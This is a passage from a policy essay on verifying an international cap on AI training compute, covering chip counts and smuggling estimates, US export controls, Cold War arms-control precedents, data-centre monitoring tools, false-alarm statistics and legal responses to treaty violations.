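These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total, because some of Oracle's chips had also been counted under "Other". Epoch works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and the top of most ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the bottom.

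Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts compute that Anthropic rents from Amazon as Amazon's.

The total is also out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the entire earlier stock. But five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States has received 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022, and China about 10 percent, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

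Whether this count is good enough depends on what a significant quantity of chips would be. One reasonable definition is the number that could reach a training cap in a year. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40 percent of full speed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 79,000 of them. Epoch's correction alone was almost 13 times that number, and its "Other" group contains 42 times that number. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a significant quantity would be 79 chips, far too few to detect with an estimate based on company accounts, so a treaty would need a registry of individual chips.

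### What plutonium has that chips lack

AI chips are harder to control than plutonium and enriched uranium, which emit radiation that instruments can detect and measure. The amount of material needed for a bomb changes little from decade to decade, while better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. Many businesses also want AI chips, whereas separated plutonium has few civilian uses. A developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, but a weapon-maker must physically possess the plutonium.

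Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without the measurement error that occurs at a plutonium plant. Advanced chip production depends on one lithography company, whereas about a dozen countries can enrich uranium. Chips last only a few years, so old stocks matter less than they do with plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. Large numbers of chips also need a great deal of power and cooling, which makes them harder to hide. Each chip can carry a secret key that proves its identity.

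That key makes a remote location check possible. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. The check fails if someone extracts the key. A disconnected chip does not reply, but inspectors then have a reason to look for it. Determining what the chip is computing requires other methods.

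In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that could estimate a chip's location, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The proposed Chip Security Act would make some form of check compulsory for advanced chips outside the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose between location signals, on-site audits and other methods. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so owners could prepare for them.

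The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

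The bill covers only chips that leave the country. Almost three quarters of recent AI compute is in the United States, and under a mutual cap China would most want to count those chips.

### How many chips smugglers moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules set thresholds for arithmetic speed and for the speed of data connections between chips. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but about the same arithmetic speed, and Washington then revised the rules to cover them, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts.

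Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips, though estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its own estimate with those of CNAS and a ChinaTalk analyst.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
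|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's central estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's. That is about eight significant quantities, as defined above, for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch used two methods. One started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The published estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on the CNAS work. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that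 is detected, which Epoch puts between 10 and 80 percent.

Some of the best evidence comes from simple accounting. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Like material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, the missing 50,000 do not prove diversion. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that the company's network of owners may have ties to China. In trade records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

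Both gaps appeared in records kept for other purposes. A treaty registry could make such comparisons routinely. But American investigators get no help from Chinese authorities, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. They would get that help if China joined a mutual limit.

### American policy from August 2025

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the more capable H200 for a 25 percent share. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) criticizes these deals as auctioning access to the highest bidder.

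The US also temporarily lifted a restriction in a deal with China. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist of foreign companies to affiliates in which blacklisted companies own at least half. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended this Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. According to *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China in return suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need.

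In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against selling advanced chips to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) included a rule that sales of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen remote users. These conditions could be useful models for a treaty, but the sales limit rises with American sales, so it does not cap China's total compute.

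Policy then tightened on 31 May, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that licence rules cover Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But BIS (2026) let legitimate data centre operators keep using their existing chips until further notice.

The rule of 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, covered rented compute. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because the chips might be diverted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week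 before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Congress may tighten the controls further. In July lawmakers moved to attach three export control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave H200 sales to case-by-case review (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

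This record is hard to call a steady commitment. In sixteen months Washington sold exemptions, suspended one control in a trade deal and tightened others, and the president thought an official might have held back enforcement for diplomatic reasons. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that the next control is negotiable too. The government was more consistent about the most advanced chips, which it kept off the Chinese market throughout. The United States had also promised China nothing, so its policy changes broke no agreement. Still, a mutual cap could not rest on licences that one party can issue or withdraw as it likes. The parties would need common rules for both countries' chips, and probably a registry that neither government controls alone.

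### What CoCom cost the allies

American controls work only if other chip-producing countries cooperate. The United States also depended on other countries' cooperation in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal group it set up in 1949 with most of its NATO allies and, later, Japan. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc.

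*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, describes how the lists tended to grow. Almost any advanced civilian technology can help an army, and crises such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made American officials want broader restrictions. In the 1970s the Pentagon also began to focus on design and manufacturing knowledge instead of finished products. Each addition closed a market to some allied company, while the whole alliance shared the security benefit. An ally therefore gained most if its own firms kept selling while other allies' firms stopped.

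In the early 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union about $17 million worth of advanced milling machinery. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track. This loss of tracking ability could cost the alliance many times what the companies earned.

CoCom slowed the Soviet Union somewhat. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was judging his own programme and may have been biased, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy's failure to make good use of the technology it obtained probably mattered more than the controls. China's companies are much better at using the technology they obtain. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar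 Arrangement, leaves each member to decide on its own exports.

ASML now faces a similar conflict of interest. Nearly 30 percent of its sales go to Chinese customers, and Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch should give up business to support a policy that Washington undermines by selling exemptions. Another bill before Congress would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. This might close a gap in the controls, but CoCom's history suggests it would also strain the alliances they depend on.

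### Does denial speed up the rival?

Controls may also encourage China to build the industry the United States wants to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, which can then spend the revenue on better chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will grow from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026.

Defenders of the controls reply that demand is of limited use without machines and memory. Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Memory is the main constraint. Much of the memory Huawei uses comes from foreign stockpiles or smuggling, and IFP's *The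 H20 Problem* describes how the company bought restricted components before controls took effect. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

Beijing also wanted its own chip industry whether or not Washington would sell it chips. When the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. This weakens the claim that American sales would have kept China dependent. But the controls may still have affected Chinese investment, because by then Beijing had good reason to expect that Washington might cut off supplies again.

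The reply is strongest for the next few years. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, although Nvidia's faster chips would keep it well ahead in total compute. Foreign governments also couldn't count chips made entirely with Chinese equipment and memory by monitoring ASML, TSMC or Korean memory plants. A cap could cover those chips only if inspectors had access to factories in China.

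## Checking that a limit is kept

Access for inspectors was also the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in 1958. The instruments of the time could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but they could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and the two sides argued for years over how many visits to allow.

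In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, against an American suggestion of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the confusion to two conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean maintained he had said eight to ten.

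The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963, while Moscow stayed at two or three. A press report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a compromise believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. By July Khrushchev would accept none. Negotiators then took only 12 days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. Both superpowers could therefore keep testing underground, and the Pentagon began preparing a series of larger tests there the next month.

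The number of inspections needed depended on how much the Soviet Union could gain from secret tests and what the United States would do if it found one, so no seismologist could have proved that seven were enough and three too few. Suppose that 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year and that ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test. Seven visits raise the chance to 53 percent, and 20 visits raise it to 90 percent. In the repeated game described earlier, a 27 percent chance would deter cheating in an ordinary rivalry, but even 53 percent would be too low for a technology that could decide a war. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed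 very few.

### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking an AI limit into three tasks. Inspectors must check that declared data centres do no forbidden work, track new chips to those data centres, and find any chips at undeclared sites. If every new chip reaches a declared site, inspectors need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focus more on checking declared sites than on the other two tasks.

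Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the few factories that make them to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. In the simplest version, inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

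### Watching declared data centres

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The table compares the main tools, drawing on Scher and Thiergart and on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

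| Method | What it can show | What it may expose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | How many chips there are and whether they are switched off | Layout, equipment and staff | Permission to enter |
| Cameras | Whether anyone moves or alters the chips | Daily routine of the building | Protecting the cameras from tampering |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are idle, training a model or running one | Little beyond the level of activity | Few tests so far |
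| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Models and data, unless the analysis is confidential | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| On-chip attestation | Which code and model a chip ran | Little, if the chip is secure | Trusting the chip's maker |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a job produces the declared result | Code, models and data, unless a trusted computer does the work | Building a computer both sides trust |

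Training and inference draw power in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of idle time and inference, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of disguised training, with a median delay of three seconds.

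This result is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought power measurements would probably not work well against a well-resourced state. But it comes from one laboratory experiment, and the detector depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the detector can miss training without showing a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. Under a treaty that allowed some training, they would also need to establish how large each run was.

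Network equipment can limit what chips do as well as measure it. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, whereas chips answering users mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting, for example, 128 chips in a group with fast connections inside it and a very slow connection to the outside. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 megabits per second would take more than 18 days to carry that, but could send hundreds of pages of text every second. Inspectors could check such a connection without seeing any code. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

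On-chip attestation uses a chip's security features to produce a signed record of what the chip ran. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Some recent Nvidia chips already offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip works on it and can prove which program is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it good enough for low-sensitivity work at a limited scale, but not yet for highly sensitive work. Chinese and American officials would also have to trust chips designed in each other's countries, such as Nvidia's and Huawei's.

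Re-running work is closer to an audit. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors repeat a sample to see whether they get the declared results. If 1 percent of the jobs are falsely declared, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample is needed because the operator compiles the register, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight.

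The operator must then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the operator needs to account for only 21 percent of that capacity, because the rest is too little to reach the cap. But the same cluster could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the year. A lower cap therefore requires much more complete records, even at sites inspectors already know about.

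Sampling also requires a computer that can repeat secret work without leaking it. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre a "tall order". *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computing equipment it trusts. Network taps would record what the data centre did, both sets of equipment would repeat the work, and the two sides would compare results under controlled conditions. Cankaya designed the system so that operators could add it quickly to existing data centres.

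Baker and colleagues add three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 500 people know and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 92 percent. With 20 people it is about 10 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the rest.

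### How soon the tools could be ready

Baker and colleagues, whose report draws partly on 18 expert interviews, think these human methods could offer some assurance with little preparation. They expect that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most of their methods needed years of research, but they thought physical access could often make up for immature technology.

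Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data centre computations, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their plan combines special verification hardware in data centres with a mutually verified centre for confidential checks. The agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Scher also co-wrote the Harack report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and Baker's.

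Until the tools are ready, a complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit that lets data centres keep working. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about its software. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable last resort for a declared site. But a shutdown would also stop permitted work, so better tools would greatly reduce what states would give up under an agreement.

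### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing needed for a violation falls, the search for undeclared sites will fail before the other two tasks do. Their analysis suggests that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the test they cite, a classifier working from satellite images missed only four facilities, all of them below that size. Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings.

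Smaller sites are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly investigate every site above 10 megawatts, but if they had to cover every site above 0.1 megawatts, even a good screening method would send them to many that were not breaking the limit.

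The cap determines whether the satellite limit matters. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but less than three days to perform 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore do much of the searching under the higher cap and little under the lower one. Better training methods would erode the higher cap's advantage too. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, then after two years the same site could match the capability of the original 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 80 days.

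The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open-source analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites by combining satellite images with electricity records, informants and intercepted communications. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities larger than 10 megawatts.

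### What an alarm means

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose that 5 percent of states cheat in a given year, and that a detector catches 80 percent of those that cheat and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that comply. In 1,000 yearly reviews, it flags 40 of the 50 cheating cases and 95 of the 950 compliant ones. Of those 135 alarms, 40, or about 30 percent, are actual cheating.

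The next table adds a second source that has the same accuracy and makes its errors independently.

| Result | Cheating cases | Honest cases | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, which raises an alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two sources, both raise an alarm | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Two sources, at least one raises an alarm | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |
| First source raises an alarm, second does not | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |

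A government that acts only when both sources agree makes far fewer false accusations, but it misses 18 of the 50 cheats instead of 10. Alternatively, it could use any single alarm to justify a closer look and wait for a second alarm before making an accusation. That takes time, and a short training run may finish first.

The second source helps much less if it tends to be wrong at the same time as the first. If the second source also gives a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, then when both raise an alarm, the state is cheating only 40 percent of the time. Two power sensors from the same manufacturer might give false alarms together because they share a fault. A power sensor and an employee's report are less likely to be wrong together, which is a good reason to combine technical and human methods.

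Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about ten million false alarms a year, too many for inspectors to investigate individually. Because a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, inspectors could instead look for alarms that persist on many chips at once. This works only if permitted jobs do not set off many sensors together.

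Governments may also interpret the same alarm differently. An official who put the chance of cheating at 5 percent before the alarm should raise it to 30 percent afterward, while one who started at 30 percent should raise it to 77 percent. More data would bring their estimates closer together, but governments would still have to decide how sure to be before accusing a rival.

### Joint research and trials

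Some researchers in rival countries are already working on the problem together. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Shih and colleagues published a paper on verification between the United States and China. They first ask how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitoring equipment in data centres under infrastructure.

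The paper does not commit either government to anything, and Shih and colleagues write that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. It may be most useful as a common starting point for officials on both sides. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Neither country is likely to accept monitoring equipment that the other designed alone. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

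There is also Chinese interest in technical proof. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The underlying mathematics can do this, but using it to check a rival's most secret work across a whole data centre is a much larger engineering problem. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends checking a narrow set of claims while withholding weights, customer data and unrelated details of the site. Amodo develops verification technology and stands to gain from demand for it, but narrow claims are easier to check and expose less.

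The oldest methods have the most practical experience behind them. Nuclear inspectors have used seals, cameras and physical counts for decades, and governments routinely watch one another with satellites. One newer method is confidential computing, and companies already sell chips that support it. According to Lawfare, such techniques let one party run agreed code on private data and show another party only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this approach in a pilot. All three were willing partners, so the pilot could not show how the approach would perform against a state determined to cheat.

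Network taps and large-scale re-running have been tried much less. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they described had yet to be built or stress-tested. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss confidential computing, re-running, physical sensors and other methods, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A useful next step would be to test several of these methods in a working commercial data centre and pay a separate team to try to defeat them.

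### Military sites

Military sites combine most of these difficulties. An army has strong reasons to keep outsiders away from its computers, and its employees can go to prison for revealing what they know. A network tap might intercept war plans, and a sample of declared computing jobs might include analysis of a spy's reports. Even the number of chips at a base could help a rival estimate what the army does there.

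Harack and colleagues think that sufficiently confidential tools could eventually check even sensitive work in military data centres. They are less optimistic about AI-enabled weapons, rating the prospects of verification as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. Weapons move around, and inspectors who studied one closely enough to understand its software might also learn how to defeat it.

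Governments could reduce the problem by keeping large AI clusters away from secret sites, as Harack and colleagues advise. A defence ministry could then run its models in a declared building that contained little else of interest to a spy. For computers that had to stay on a base, inspectors might measure only the electricity supply. A base limited to 10 megawatts could power at most about 10,000 H100s. That would be useful evidence under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but almost worthless under one of 10²⁴, and it would become less useful as chips became more efficient.

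Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to resolve suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, including a military base. The host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. In the convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection, although several publicly accused others of violations. An inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser, and the accused could have demanded one in return.

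## Responding when a party breaks the limit

Governments never requested a challenge inspection, so they also avoided having to act on the result. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that responding to a violation mattered more than detecting it. In *After Detection—What?* (Iklé 1961), he argued that a government planning a violation worries mainly about the other side's reaction. Even near-certain detection will not stop a government that expects to discourage, get around or absorb that reaction.

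Iklé had listed four possible reactions a year earlier in a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960): an outcry in world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military measures to restore the balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, sets out Iklé's view of each. He thought international outcry would fade quickly. Political and economic sanctions would deter cautious violators more than bold ones, and the injured government might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Restoring the balance would also deter little, because a violator that was caught would end up where it would have been without an agreement, while one that escaped detection would gain an advantage.

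Iklé therefore wanted a response that left the violator worse off than before, mainly through higher military spending directed against it. Voters in the injured country would have to make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and accepting a greater risk of an arms race. He doubted they would.

His argument against mere restoration is too strong for some limits. In the repeated game described earlier, the threat of losing a valuable limit deters cheating in an ordinary rivalry without any further penalty. That threat fails when the technology could decide a war, or when the violator no longer values the limit.

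Iklé was more convincing about democracies' reluctance to respond. In the 1980s Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained that Americans were quibbling over legal trivia about Soviet violations when they should have been discussing the state of their own forces. Roberts adds that allies often find it easier to dispute American evidence than to share the burden of acting on it. The Reagan administration never convinced many allies that Soviet forces and their proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the allies had some reason for doubt. Countries that a violation does not threaten also have little reason to help. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

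Roberts found few cases of outsiders restoring compliance without regime change. He treated Iraq and North Korea as the decisive tests. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed, and North Korea exploded a nuclear device in 2006.

A government that wants to avoid both outcomes must establish the facts, settle who may judge them, choose a penalty that fits the breach, and state the conditions for lifting it. International law gives some guidance on each.

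### What the law allows

Under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may stop performing a treaty if another party commits a material breach. A material breach is repudiating the treaty without a right to do so, or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured state may end it or suspend all or part of it. If there are more, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement. A state acting alone may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This rule suits arms limits because one secret arsenal endangers every state that has disarmed.

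The convention requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. In the earlier example, a cluster of one million chips could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, so an AI treaty would need its own, shorter deadlines.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes in response to another state's prior wrong. It leaves the treaty in force. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and its commentary, *Countermeasures*, explains them. The injured state must demand compliance, give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, although it may first take urgent steps such as freezing assets. The measure may target only the responsible state and must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must use it to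 obtain compliance, not to punish. A state that acts on a mistaken accusation may be held responsible for its own breach.

Courts judge only roughly whether retaliation is proportionate. In the 1970s France stopped an American airline from switching to a different-sized aircraft in London, and the United States ordered the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this response, although it was financially harsher than France's action, because an important principle of American aviation policy was at stake. But when Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube, the International Court of Justice found the response excessive because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

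None of these conditions applies to retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. Most of what Iklé recommended is retorsion, since a state that has not promised to limit its military budget may raise it. Refusing to sell chips is also retorsion unless the seller has promised to supply them.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might help direct a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found an interior radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, it was 479 feet long, stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed northeast across Soviet territory.

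Soviet officials maintained that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, although an internal Soviet note of December 1986 conceded that it contradicted the ABM Treaty. A lawful site would have been in the far northeast of Siberia, where the climate made it very difficult to build and staff a station. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that Moscow should have negotiated an exception. The two governments had settled earlier disputes over unclear parts of the treaty through agreed statements, according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

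The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty, kept accusing Moscow of violating it and demanded that the Soviets demolish the radar. The Soviet Union offered to dismantle it if Washington promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. It also offered to turn the station into an international space research centre. Washington rejected both offers. After a conference to review the treaty stalled over the radar in August 1988, the United States began to delay other nuclear arms talks, according to Asia Times.

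In September 1989 Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation. Evidence that dismantling had begun did not appear until May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

The United States gave up little by responding this way. It kept the protection of the treaty, and The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out that the violation had helped the Reagan administration argue for its own missile defence programme. The Soviet Union lost a 30-storey station, and both countries waited longer for a treaty reducing strategic weapons, which they signed in 1991.

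Pressure worked partly because Gorbachev wanted and needed that treaty, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). Prominent American supporters of arms control also agreed that the radar was a violation, so Moscow could not dismiss the charge as coming only from hardliners. Still, almost seven years passed between the radar's discovery and its demolition. Washington could wait because the radar was unfinished, but a military could use a secretly trained AI model throughout such a delay.

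### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2013 American officials raised concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and in July 2014 they publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty.

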